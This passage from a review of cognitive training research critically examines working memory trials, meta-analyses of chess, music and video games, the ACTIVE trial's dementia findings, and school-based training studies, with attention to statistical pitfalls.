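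The researchers measured each ability with several tests and estimated the change in what those tests had in common. The table shows how much more the trained groups gained than the comparison groups, in standard deviations.

| Ability, measured with untrained tests | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, same procedures with new material | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning | 0.19 | −0.02 |
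| Memory for words, numbers and figures | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The trained groups gained between 0.9 and 1.5 standard deviations more than the comparison groups on the working memory tasks they had practised. The younger adults' gain in reasoning was statistically significant and was measured across nine varied tasks, so it is harder to dismiss than a gain on one matrix test. After a hundred hours of training, that gain would be about 3 points on an IQ scale.

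Even this may overstate what the training did. The comparison group was passive, while the trained participants earned up to 1,950 euros and had good reason to feel they had accomplished something. The researchers answered that general motivation should have raised all scores together, but gains in practised working memory were perfectly correlated with gains in untrained working memory and much less correlated with gains in the other kind of memory. This argument is reasonable for memory, but they couldn't make it for reasoning, because participants differed too little in how much their reasoning had improved.

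The older adults' gain in working memory is also doubtful. It came mostly from one test, sorting animals by size, on which the trained group started behind the comparison group (57 per cent correct against 63). Groups that start low by chance tend to catch up even without training.

In 2010, Owen and colleagues tested many more people, with far less training for each. They recruited 11,430 adults through a BBC science programme to train online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a mixture of memory, attention and arithmetic, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. All three groups improved at what they practised. On four untrained tests, the trained groups did hardly any better than the control group, although the trial was large enough to detect differences of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People who had trained on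 memory could remember 0.03 more digits than before, compared with 0.2 more in the control group.

Participants did about 24 sessions on average, or four hours of training at the recommended minimum of ten minutes each. Critics objected that this was too little, which is a fair response to any claim that brain training can never work. But people who did more sessions did not gain noticeably more on the untrained tests, and four hours is more than the shortest course in the 2008 experiments.

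In 2018, Stojanoski, Owen and colleagues published a smaller study designed to make transfer as easy as possible. They chose working memory tasks that involved very similar mental skills and brain activity, then trained people on one and tested them on another. Across two experiments with 72 participants, people improved considerably at the trained tasks, but on the similar ones they scored almost the same as people who had not trained.

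This seems to conflict with Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues' *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, which found near transfer. Participants practised complex span tasks, which require people to remember a list while doing something else between the items. They improved on similar tasks with different materials, but not in fluid intelligence. The most likely way to reconcile the two results is that people learn a procedure, which helps them when only the material changes but not when a different procedure calls on what psychologists regard as the same ability. COGITO fits this explanation, since the younger adults improved at versions of the practised tasks with new material and barely at all on complex span tasks (though many of them were close to the maximum score on those before they began). Redick and colleagues' results fit it too,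 since they found no transfer from the dual n-back to other tests of working memory.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

In recent trials, researchers have mostly kept the same design and looked for a better programme or for people who respond more to training. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end* randomly assigned 103 healthy older adults to a commercial brain training app or an active control for three months. The app users improved at every task they trained on but did no better than the controls on tests of working memory, processing speed, attention and language.

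Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children*, trained Chinese fifth-graders for ten sessions of 40 minutes. Twenty children practised a 2-back, 18 divided the time between the 2-back and a task that required them to ignore distracting fish on either side of a target, and 20 controls learned typing and basic office software. Skill at the 2-back carried over between letters and digits. Children who practised with the fish also got better at the same task with arrows. Neither group improved more than the controls in fluid intelligence or task switching, so the mixed training produced only two kinds of near transfer.

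Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*. They assigned 89 children, about nine years old, to six sessions of working memory games (29 children) or sliding-block puzzles (30), or to no training (30). They report gains in working memory and in exact arithmetic, such as 715 + 42, and a possible gain in inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a distraction or an impulse. They found no improvement in estimating which of two quantities was larger.

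The evidence that training improved inhibitory control is weak. The children saw two digits and picked the one with the larger value, ignoring which was printed larger. Tao and colleagues scored them on their average reaction time over all correct answers, but in two-thirds of the trials the printed size did not conflict with the value, so there was nothing to inhibit. A child who only learned to respond faster would therefore get a better score. The training games also included practice at inhibition, so the children had already practised part of what was tested.

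The arithmetic result would matter more if it held up, since schools care about arithmetic. But the trial used five outcome tests. If training had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold would be about 23 per cent. The groups were similar in age and in the balance of boys and girls, but they may not have been equally good at arithmetic to begin with. The average scores of two random groups of 30 will differ by at least a quarter of a standard deviation about a third of the time. An improvement in exact arithmetic after six sessions is surprising enough that another school should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the result.

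Nguyen, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, tested whether older adults benefit more from varied training. They divided 66 healthy people, averaging about 70 years old, into three groups of 22. One group trained only working memory, another trained working memory, inhibition and task switching, and the third was an active control. Each participant did nine hours on a tablet over four weeks. The groups were similar in age, education and simple reaction speed, and nobody dropped out.

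With 22 people in a group, the trial can reliably detect only large effects, though adjusting for pretest scores helps somewhat. Nguyen and colleagues put couples and friends who joined together into the same group so that they would not find out about the other programmes. This protects the comparison from expectation effects, but spouses share habits and circumstances, so 22 people who include several couples provide less information than 22 strangers. Some of the outcomes are questionnaires about well-being and how well people think their minds are working, which Nguyen and colleagues count as far transfer. People can report that sort of improvement when their test scores have not changed, as the dual n-back users did in Redick and colleagues' trial.

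## What the trials show when they are pooled

Most trials of cognitive training are too small to settle much on their own. A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, which gives a more precise estimate than any one of them. Researchers have done many meta-analyses of cognitive training and still disagree about its effects. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which trials are included and what their control groups did.

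### How a meta-analysis reaches its average

A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise trials, which are mostly the larger ones. If trial $i$ found an effect $g_i$, the average is

$$\bar{g} = \frac{\sum w_i g_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance that chance alone would produce in a trial of that size, roughly $2/n$ when each of two groups has $n$ people and the effect is small. $\tau^2$ is the variance between trials beyond what chance explains. It might arise because some programmes work better than others, or because children respond more than adults do.

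Suppose five trials test the same programme. The weights below assume that $\tau^2$ is zero.

| Trial | People per group | Weight | Effect found | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 0.05 | Yes |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.60 | Yes |
| C | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| D | 20 | 10 | −0.10 | No |
| E | 20 | 10 | −0.50 | No |

The weighted average of all five trials is 0.05. But if the researchers behind D and E never publish their disappointing results, publication bias raises the weighted average to (50 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.20) / 70 = 0.15, because only the other three trials are counted. Weighting reduces the bias, since a plain average of the three published trials would be 0.28. It helps less when results vary a lot between trials, because a larger $\tau^2$ makes the weights more equal. With $\tau^2$ = 0.04, the weighted average of the published trials rises to 0.21.

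Passive control groups cause a different error. Suppose the three published trials all compared training with doing nothing, and expecting to improve adds 0.10 to the trained groups' scores. Every effect then rises by 0.10, so the average rises from 0.15 to 0.25. Larger trials would not fix this, because the error is the same at any sample size.

Analysts can try to correct for publication bias by checking whether small trials report larger effects than big ones. The precision-effect test (PET) fits a line relating each trial's effect to its standard error. The corrected estimate is the line's value at a standard error of zero, which would require an infinitely large trial. A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error instead. For the three published trials above, PET gives −0.23 and PEESE gives −0.04. Both overcorrect, since the full set gives 0.05, and PET is much further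 off. Three trials are too few for these tests, but the two methods can disagree just as much on real data.

### The second-order meta-analysis of 2019

In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) pooled 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The main use of this second-order meta-analysis is to check whether the averages for different programmes or populations differ by more than chance. Each study could count in only one of the averages being compared, and needed a control group, a pretest and participants who had not selected themselves for the training.

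They built three models. The first covered the effect of working memory training on other memory tests, which they counted as near transfer (99 samples). The second covered its effect on everything else, such as reasoning, processing speed and language, which they counted as far transfer (119 samples). The third added the far transfer effects of chess, music, video games and exergames, which combine mental games with physical exercise (233 samples in all). They ran each model with all control groups and again with only active controls, and with and without a correction for publication bias. The table shows the least strict and strictest versions of the first two models.

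| Population | Near, all controls, uncorrected | Near, active controls, corrected | Far, all controls, uncorrected | Far, active controls, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing children | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Children with learning disabilities | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Adults | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Older adults | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

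Near transfer remained under the stricter analysis, and its size depended on who was training. Chance explained only about a quarter of the differences between populations in the uncorrected figures, and about half in the stricter ones. Far transfer was small before any correction, and the four averages were closer together than chance would predict. The overall average fell from 0.12 to 0.03 when Sala and colleagues excluded the passive controls, and correcting for publication bias removed most of what was left.

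Even the starting figure of 0.1 standard deviations is modest, equal to 1.5 points on an IQ scale. It would move a person in the middle of a group of 100 up about four places. If you picked one trained and one untrained person at random, the trained one would score higher 53 per cent of the time instead of 50. A trial would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. A gain of that size might still be worth having if it lasted for years and the training were cheap and reached every child in a country. But the 2019 analysis used only tests taken straight after training, because too few studies had tested people again later.

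Sala and colleagues suspect that near transfer occurred because trainees got better at a type of task, not because their working memory grew, since a larger capacity should also have helped with reasoning. If the gain of 0.19 on memory tests came entirely from the general factor, and memory tests load 0.7 on that factor and reasoning tests 0.8, reasoning scores would have risen by about 0.22, but far transfer in the same strict analysis was only 0.01.

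One of their choices biases the result. When PET found no clear positive effect, they generally used whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. For action video games, PET gave −0.42, PEESE gave −0.11, and three versions of a third method (trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary trials until the results look symmetrical) gave −0.03, −0.01 and 0.03. They chose −0.01 because they assumed that training cannot make people worse. This rule moves every programme's estimate towards zero, which partly explains why the corrected figures agree. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the rule, because the average over all the programmes was already down to 0.04 with active controls and no correction for publication bias.

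### Chess, music and video games

The third model's far transfer results for the added programmes were as follows, with the number of samples in brackets.

| Programme | All controls, uncorrected | Active controls, uncorrected | Active controls, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, children | 0.13 (9) | 0.05 (3) | 0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 (36) | 0.03 (18) | −0.02 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 (32) | 0.10 (25) | −0.01 |
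| Other video games, adults | 0.15 (16) | 0.03 (6) | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 (10) | −0.03 (4) | −0.03 |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 (11) | 0.08 (8) | −0.02 |

Sala and Gobet's 2017 review put the average effect of chess on children at 0.34, and at 0.38 for mathematics. The 2019 analysis excluded 18 of the 24 chess studies, mostly because the children had chosen to take part, there was no pretest, or the outcome was a questionnaire instead of a test. It added three newer studies, for a total of nine, and the average fell to 0.13. Only three of the nine had an active control group, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for those three runs from −0.15 to 0.25. The pooled trials therefore give little reason to think that chess makes children better at other things, but they can't exclude a modest benefit.

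Music has many more trials, and researchers disagree about what they show. In the 2017 review, music lessons had an average effect of 0.25 against passive controls and 0.03 against active ones. Sala and Gobet found the same pattern in 2020 with a larger set of 54 studies and 6,984 children, and concluded that music lessons do nothing for other abilities. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reran that analysis with the original data and code. They found that some active control groups had practised the skill that was later tested. Some children, for example, trained on the sounds of words and were then tested on the sounds of words. Music lessons that produced equal scores would have done rather well, but the comparison would show no effect.

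This objection is fair, because these controls prepared people specifically for the tests. Bigand and Tillmann removed the 21 most lopsided comparisons, then the studies without a pretest, then seven results with an unusually strong influence on the average, which left an effect of 0.234. They also found no significant difference between trials with active and passive controls, or between randomised and non-randomised trials.

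However, the 0.234 still includes the passive-control trials, and the average over all the trials was already 0.184 before Bigand and Tillmann removed any. The active-control trials alone give a better comparison. Their 110 results originally averaged 0.056, and the 21 from unfair trials that Bigand and Tillmann removed averaged −0.126. If every result counted equally, the remaining 89 would average about 0.10. This rough calculation suggests that Sala and Gobet's figure for music was somewhat too low and that 0.234 is too high.

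The reanalysis also shows how much a conclusion can depend on small decisions. After excluding five influential results from the trials without active controls, Sala and Gobet found that randomised trials gave smaller effects than non-randomised ones (*p* = .042). Bigand and Tillmann report that the same code flagged nine influential results, and that the difference was no longer significant after all nine were excluded (*p* = .194).

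*Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability* (Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet, 2018) found small or null effects. In the same year, Bediou and colleagues pooled trials of action games (fast-moving games such as first-person shooters) and reported an average effect of 0.34. Sala and colleagues reply that both checks for publication bias in Bediou and colleagues' article suggested that 0.34 was too high. Gobet and Sala add that Green and Bavelier's laboratory had reported much larger effects than everyone else. They think this is probably because some of its results went unreported and others appeared as if they came from separate samples, and they note that the laboratory has since published corrections.

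The two sides also average different things. *Prêt-à-Jouer* (2026), which proposes using commercial games to study perception, sums up the meta-analyses as showing that action games most reliably improve perception and attention. Someone who spends weeks spotting enemies at the edge of a screen has arguably practised part of what a test of visual attention measures. Sala and Gobet describe an experiment with four action games in which people improved only at the abilities their game demanded. If so, some of the benefit of action games is nearer transfer than the word "cognitive" suggests, and averaging it with other results will make it look smaller.

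This explanation does not account for every result. *A game-factors approach to cognitive benefits from video-game training* (2023) found gains of 0.27 in attention and perception and 0.31 in higher-order cognition, after adjusting for the tendency of less precise studies to report larger effects. The gain in higher-order cognition is hard to reconcile with a far transfer effect of zero, though its confidence interval is wide (0.10 to 0.51). The same analysis found no improvement in memory (−0.14, not significant), which is evidence against a rise in general ability.

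### The dispute over whether the answer is zero

In 2015, Au and colleagues, including Jaeggi and Buschkuehl from the original 2008 experiment, pooled trials of n-back training and found an average gain of 0.24 in fluid intelligence, or between 3 and 4 IQ points. According to Sala and colleagues, a reanalysis by Dougherty and colleagues the next year showed that the effect disappeared in studies with active controls. Au and colleagues later argued that the type of control group doesn't meaningfully affect the result, which Gobet and Sala dispute. The 2019 figures for far transfer from working memory training support Gobet and Sala, since the average fell from 0.12 to 0.03 when comparisons with passive controls were excluded. But studies weren't randomly assigned a type of control group, so the gap could also reflect other differences between trials with active controls and trials with passive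 ones.

The disagreement has been public for years. *From Sensation to Action* (2026), a review of mental and motor training, recounts that 70 scientists signed a letter criticising the brain-training industry's claims. Another 133 agreed that the claims were exaggerated but replied that growing evidence made the question worth pursuing. In 2019, Green and 47 colleagues proposed standards for future studies and recommended more funding. They argued that each kind of training is different and will have its own pattern of effects, and that past studies had used such different methods that comparing them was difficult or impossible.

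Gobet and Sala think researchers should check that results differ by more than chance before looking for reasons why they differ. They borrow an example from Schmidt and Hunter's textbook on meta-analysis, which simulates 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. Each study had about 40 people and the same true correlation of 0.33, but the observed correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 were statistically significant. The link also seemed to be stronger in large organisations than in small ones and to depend on the workers' age, even though Schmidt and Hunter had assigned the ages and organisations at random. Gobet and Sala believe that cognitive training researchers have often been explaining patterns of this kind.

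This is a strong reply to anyone who points to a few positive trials, but a weaker one to the claim that a particular programme works. The third model compared only ten averages, most with standard errors of around 0.05 or more, so real differences of a few hundredths between programmes would not show up. There is also some excess variation within the field. Gobet and Sala note that a laboratory in Padua found medium to large effects in nearly all of its studies of one memory programme for older adults, while other laboratories using the same programme found small effects or none. Many of the Padua controls had filled in questionnaires about their lives, which is a more likely explanation for the larger effects than anything special about the training.

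Gobet and Sala also reject the idea that training helps some people even though the average effect is zero. They argue that it would then have to harm others by the same amount, and that nobody has explained how memory games could do harm. Their argument holds if the average is exactly zero. But an average of 0.04 could also mean that training raised the scores of one person in ten by 0.4 and did nothing for the rest. The pooled results can't rule that out, although no one has found a reliable way to identify such people beforehand.

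### Does updating practice transfer more than span practice?

Most meta-analyses pool all kinds of working memory training. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates span tasks, such as digit span, from updating tasks, such as the n-back, in which people continually replace the items they hold in mind. It covers 55 studies, with 3,492 healthy participants in total, that trained people on one kind of task and tested them on the other. The training in each study became harder as people improved.

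If transfer between span and updating tasks depends only on how similar they are, it should be equally strong in both directions. If it depends on practising an ability that many tasks need, span training should improve updating more than updating training improves span, since both tasks involve holding items in mind. If a demanding task exercises everything that an easier one requires, the reverse should hold, because updating is the more demanding task.

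| Trained on | Tested on | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Span | 42 | 0.176 | 0.104 to 0.249 |
| Span | Updating | 16 | 0.048 | −0.078 to 0.173 |
| Updating | Outside working memory | 35 | 0.120 | 0.048 to 0.192 |
| Span | Outside working memory | 11 | 0.008 | −0.102 to 0.118 |

The tests outside working memory included processing speed, mathematics, intelligence and school achievement. Updating training had a statistically significant effect both within and outside working memory, while span training had no significant effect on either. That alone does not show that updating training transfers better, and neither difference between the two kinds of training reached the usual threshold of .05 (*p* = .073 within working memory and .076 outside it). Fu and colleagues call the difference within working memory marginal in their results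 but significant in their discussion. Their figures imply that it is about 0.13, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.27. Updating training is more likely than not to transfer better, but there may be no difference, particularly since only 16 studies tested transfer from span to updating.

The clearest asymmetry was in participants under 18. Updating training improved their span by 0.36, while span training changed their updating by −0.06 (*p* < .001). In adults the figures were 0.16 and 0.09, which did not differ significantly. Fu and colleagues suggest that a developing brain makes the asymmetry stronger. But the result for young people comes from only nine studies, and neither direction of transfer differed significantly between young people and adults.

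The biggest problem is that Fu and colleagues required every study to have a control group, but their main analyses do not separate active controls from passive ones. This matters most for the effect of 0.120 outside working memory. Sala and colleagues found an effect of the same size, 0.12, for working memory training, but it shrank to 0.03 when they dropped the passive controls. Nothing in the new result shows that the 0.120 would shrink any less. If passive controls were more common in studies of updating training, that alone could even produce an asymmetry. Fu and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but they ran that test on the transfer between span and updating tasks, so it is weak evidence about outcomes outside working memory.

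Fu and colleagues use the asymmetry to explain why earlier meta-analyses disagree. They say that those that looked only at updating tasks tended to find small but reliable transfer, while those that included span training tended to find less. This may explain some of the disagreement. But Fu and colleagues count a 2017 analysis by Soveri and colleagues among those that found transfer, while Sala and colleagues cite it as having found no far transfer in healthy adults. When an effect is this small, researchers can look at the same number and disagree about whether it matters.

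Fu and colleagues point out that theories based on the similarity of tasks, such as Thorndike and Woodworth's, do not predict an asymmetry without extra assumptions, but a simple assumption would be enough. Suppose a span task requires holding items and keeping them in order, and an updating task requires both of those plus replacing old items with new ones. Updating practice then covers everything in the span task, while span practice covers only two-thirds of the updating task.

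More practice did not produce more transfer in either direction. But three-quarters of the studies involved ten hours of training or less, so this result is weak evidence about what might happen after a hundred hours, the amount of training in the COGITO study.

### People with mild cognitive impairment

Sala and colleagues accepted that training might help some particular groups. One candidate is older people with mild cognitive impairment, whose memory or thinking has measurably declined but who can still manage everyday life. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, found eight randomised trials of computer-based training for this group, with 722 participants.

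Straight after training, the average effect was 0.14 on tests of the trained abilities and 0.23 on tests of other abilities. Far transfer would not be expected to exceed near transfer, and it did so here because of a single trial. That trial, a Chinese hospital study that compared training with health education, reported a far transfer effect of 1.97, comparable to gaining 30 IQ points in eight weeks. Without it, the average far transfer effect was 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.25. The trial had only 60 participants, but it could shift the average this much because the results of the eight trials varied so widely that the model gave large and small trials almost equal weight. Luo and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias because it analysed only the people who had completed all the assessments.

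At least twelve weeks after training ended, the average effect was −0.07 for near transfer (four trials) and 0.02 for far transfer (five trials). With so few trials, a small lasting benefit remains possible. Only three trials measured everyday functioning straight after training. Their average slightly favoured the control groups (−0.16), but the confidence interval ran from −0.66 to 0.33, so the true effect could easily be a benefit or a harm.

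## Large trials with results in school and old age

Most trials of cognitive training end with tests soon after the last session, so they can't show whether older people stay independent longer or children do better at school. A few large trials have followed people for years to find out. The best known is ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), a US trial that began in 1998 with funding from the National Institutes of Health.

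### The ACTIVE trial

Researchers in six US cities recruited people aged 65 and over who lived independently and had no serious cognitive problems. They randomly assigned 2,802 people, with an average age of 74, to memory training, reasoning training, speed training or no contact. Each group had about 700 people. Those in training attended ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks.

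The memory group learned strategies for remembering word lists and texts, such as forming mental pictures. The reasoning group learned to find the pattern in a series such as a, c, e, g, i and supply the next item. The speed group trained on a computer task, which NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes. Participants first identified which of two objects had flashed in the centre of the screen, as the flashes became shorter and shorter. Later they also had to spot a target near the edge. Only the speed training became harder as each person improved.

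People who completed at least eight of the ten sessions qualified for booster training. The researchers randomly chose about 1,100 of them for up to four more sessions 11 months after the training and another four at 35 months. Of these, 60 per cent completed both rounds and 15 per cent completed neither.

Willis, Tennstedt and colleagues (2006), in *Long-term Effects of Cognitive Training on Everyday Functional Outcomes in Older Adults*, reported the five-year results, and Rebok, Ball and colleagues (2014), in *Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial*, reported the ten-year results. The table gives each group's advantage over the no-contact group, in standard deviations, at five and ten years.

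| Training | Memory tests | Reasoning tests | Speed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.23, 0.06 | −0.01, −0.02 | −0.01, −0.07 |
| Reasoning | 0.05, −0.11 | 0.26, 0.23 | 0.15, 0.005 |
| Speed | 0.05, −0.05 | 0.02, −0.06 | 0.76, 0.66 |

Ten sessions of reasoning or speed training still had a measurable effect a decade later. But the benefit was almost entirely limited to the trained ability. The one exception, a gain of 0.15 in speed after reasoning training, had disappeared by ten years. The large effect of speed training is also less general than the word "speed" suggests, because the tests required people to identify and locate objects that appeared briefly on a screen, which is what they had practised.

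After ten years, all three trained groups reported less difficulty than the controls with daily tasks such as cooking, shopping and managing money. The advantages were 0.48 for memory training, 0.38 for reasoning and 0.36 for speed. But when the researchers watched people do everyday tasks, such as finding information on a medicine label, making change or looking up a telephone number, no group differed from the controls by more than 0.05.

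The memory group reported the largest benefit in daily life, although by then its memory was no better than the control group's. If improved abilities had made daily life easier, that group should have benefited least. Participants knew whether they had received training, and Willis and colleagues acknowledged that this could have influenced the answers. Rebok and colleagues argue that the observed tasks are really cognitive tests, so narrow training would not be expected to improve them. That may be true, but the researchers originally chose those tasks to detect transfer to daily life.

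The one positive result on the observed tasks came at five years, when people in the speed group who had been offered boosters did 0.30 standard deviations better on everyday tasks requiring speed, such as reacting to road signs, than those who had not been offered them. By ten years, boosters made no difference to any observed task.

Other outcomes were also mixed. *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* notes that people trained in speed or reasoning caused fewer car collisions over six years but were in more collisions that were not their fault, with no overall benefit. Sprague, Phillips and Ross (2019), in *Cognitive Training Attenuates Age-Related Decline in Physical Function Across 10 Years*, found that assignment to training had no significant effect on grip strength or two other physical measures. They found some benefits of speed training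 when they analysed people by the training they had actually received, but people who attend more sessions may be healthier to begin with.

### Dementia diagnoses after 20 years

Edwards and colleagues (2017) reported that speed training lowered the risk of dementia over ten years. The hazard ratio was 0.71, so at any given time, people without dementia in the speed group were developing it at 71 per cent of the control group's rate. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 0.50 to 0.998, which makes the result only just significant. The result also relied on the trial's own interviews and tests, and only 44 per cent of participants remained in the trial at ten years.

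Coe, Miller and colleagues avoided both problems in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (February 2026) by using insurance records. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, keeps the diagnoses that doctors submit with their claims for payment. They matched nearly all the participants to these records, then excluded 725 people who had private Medicare plans, for which the records are incomplete, and a few who already had dementia or died in the year they enrolled. They followed the remaining 2,021 people until the end of 2019.

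The hazard ratios below compare each group with the controls, adjusting for differences in age, health, education and other factors. "Without boosters" means that people qualified for boosters but were not randomly chosen to receive them.

| Group | People | Received a dementia diagnosis | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 491 | 48.7% | 1 | |
| Memory, everyone | 516 | 44.8% | 0.85 | 0.70 to 1.02 |
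| Reasoning, everyone | 502 | 44.4% | 0.88 | 0.73 to 1.07 |
| Speed, everyone | 512 | 43.6% | 0.87 | 0.72 to 1.05 |
| Memory with boosters | 271 | 45.4% | 0.86 | 0.68 to 1.07 |
| Memory without boosters | 185 | 42.7% | 0.84 | 0.66 to 1.06 |
| Reasoning with boosters | 264 | 45.1% | 0.83 | 0.66 to 1.04 |
| Reasoning without boosters | 185 | 41.1% | 0.96 | 0.76 to 1.21 |
| Speed with boosters | 264 | 39.8% | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
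| Speed without boosters | 201 | 45.8% | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.27 |

Marilyn Albert, one of the researchers, called ACTIVE "a gold-standard study" in Michigan Public's *This form of mental exercise may cut dementia risk for decades* (2026). Speed training with boosters lowered the rate of new dementia diagnoses over time by 25 per cent, which headlines reported as a 25 per cent reduction in dementia. The share of people who ever received a diagnosis was 18 per cent lower, at 40 per cent compared with 49 per cent in the control group.

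The most reliable way to analyse a randomised trial is to compare everyone assigned to a treatment with everyone assigned to the control group. On that comparison, none of the three kinds of training differed significantly from the control group, and their ratios were almost identical. The trained groups combined had a rate about 13 per cent lower than the controls, with an interval for the ratio of roughly 0.75 to 1.00. This could be a small real benefit, but it isn't evidence for speed training in particular. It could come from something all three kinds of training shared, such as regular meetings with other people, or the single control group could have had an unusually high rate by chance.

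Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia* that the booster groups include only people who completed most of their training, while the control group includes everyone. The control group therefore includes people who would have been too ill to finish the training, and the booster groups do not. This flaw is real but probably small. About 10 per cent of trained people did not qualify for boosters, and 52 per cent of them later received a dementia diagnosis. If the control group contained the same share of such people, removing them would lower its rate of dementia diagnosis only from 48.7 to 48.3 per cent.

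A fairer comparison is between speed-trained people who were randomly chosen for boosters and those who qualified but were not chosen. Coe and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 0.81 for this comparison, with an interval of 0.66 to 1.00, which is hard to reconcile with their table. The two groups' ratios against the same controls, 0.75 and 1.01, imply a ratio of about 0.74 between them, and with only 105 and 92 diagnoses, the interval should be about a third wider. The reported ratio and interval are close to what you would get by comparing the boosted speed group with everyone else in the study, but the article does not describe the analysis that way. A rough recalculation gives 0.74, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.98, or 0.76, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.01, without the adjustments for health and background. The boosters may have helped, but the evidence is borderline with or without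 those adjustments.

It would also be odd if the benefit depended entirely on the boosters. Speed training without boosters had no apparent effect on dementia, although it made people faster. If faster processing protects against dementia, those people should have had some protection too. The interval for that group is wide enough to allow a modest benefit, but if there was one, the boosters would matter less than the headline result suggests.

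Coe and colleagues compared six booster and non-booster groups, which gave six chances of a significant result, and did not correct for this. The earlier ACTIVE reports did, by requiring a *p*-value below .008 and giving 99 per cent intervals. By that standard, the interval for speed training with boosters would run from about 0.55 to 1.03, and the result would not be significant. The preregistration, a public record of the planned analysis, also left out the boosters. Coe and colleagues say this was an oversight. They correctly note that boosters were part of the trial's design from the start, but the design did not commit anyone to this comparison. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training*, list other outcomes that the team planned to study after 20 years, including health care costs and credit scores, so there were further opportunities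 for a chance finding.

ACTIVE used a no-contact control group rather than a placebo group because earlier studies had found that social contact alone did not affect cognitive abilities or daily functioning. The memory and reasoning groups can serve as active controls, since they met just as often and could also receive booster sessions. The boosted speed group's rate was only 10 to 13 per cent lower than theirs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The claim that only speed training works therefore rests on one result being significant and the others not, even though the differences between them are small.

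Using insurance records to identify dementia has two advantages. The doctors who made the diagnoses had nothing to do with the trial, and the records include people who had dropped out of it. The method correctly classifies about 85 to 90 per cent of people who have dementia, and about the same share of people who don't. If errors were equally common in every group, they would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one. But a diagnosis depends on seeing a doctor and on having relatives who notice a decline, so a later diagnosis does not necessarily mean that the disease began later.

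The article discloses that Karlene Ball, one of the researchers, owns stock in Posit Science and sits on its scientific advisory board. Posit Science sells the speed training as part of its BrainHQ programme. Ball is not listed among those who did the statistical analysis, and public agencies paid for the trial. The conflict is a reason to want an independent replication, but the statistical problems would exist without it.

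Even if speed training does delay dementia, the benefit may not be transfer. Training could slow a disease without improving any unpractised ability, just as physical exercise might protect the brain without teaching people to reason. If speed training had delayed dementia by strengthening abilities in general, the speed group should have done better than the controls on memory and reasoning tests at ten years, but it did slightly worse on both. Protection against dementia would be important for public health, but it would not contradict the evidence that practice has narrow effects on ability.

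Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) suggests that speed training may work because it adapts to each person and builds automatic skills instead of conscious strategies. These explanations are plausible, but the trial has not established that the kinds of training differ in their effects. A larger trial called PACT may settle whether they do. It has enrolled about 7,500 people aged 65 and over, who are to complete 45 sessions over several years. Michigan Public reports that the first results will probably arrive in 2028.

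### Memory training and chess in schools

Children might benefit more than older adults, because a small improvement in memory or attention could help them learn more from every later lesson. Four large studies have tested this idea, with conflicting results.

*Academic Outcomes 2 Years After Working Memory Training for Children With Low Working Memory* (Roberts and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in Australia that screened 1,723 children aged six and seven and selected the 452 with the weakest working memory. Half did 20 to 25 sessions of Cogmed, a commercial programme of memory games, during the school day, while the other half had their usual lessons. The trained children did better on one of four memory measures for a year, but that gain had disappeared by two years. Their reading and spelling never improved more than the other children's. After two years they were 3 points behind in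 mathematics, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. This may be because they missed ordinary lessons, or it may be chance.

Jerrim and colleagues tested chess lessons in 100 English primary schools with about 4,000 pupils. In half of the schools, children aged nine and ten had an hour of chess a week for 30 weeks, taught by outside tutors during school hours. A year after the lessons ended, their scores in the national mathematics test were almost identical to those in the other schools (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). Because the trial assigned whole schools, it was less precise than a trial that assigned the same number of pupils individually, and it could easily have missed a benefit of 0.1 standard deviations. But its results do not support the much larger effects reported in earlier chess studies with weaker designs.

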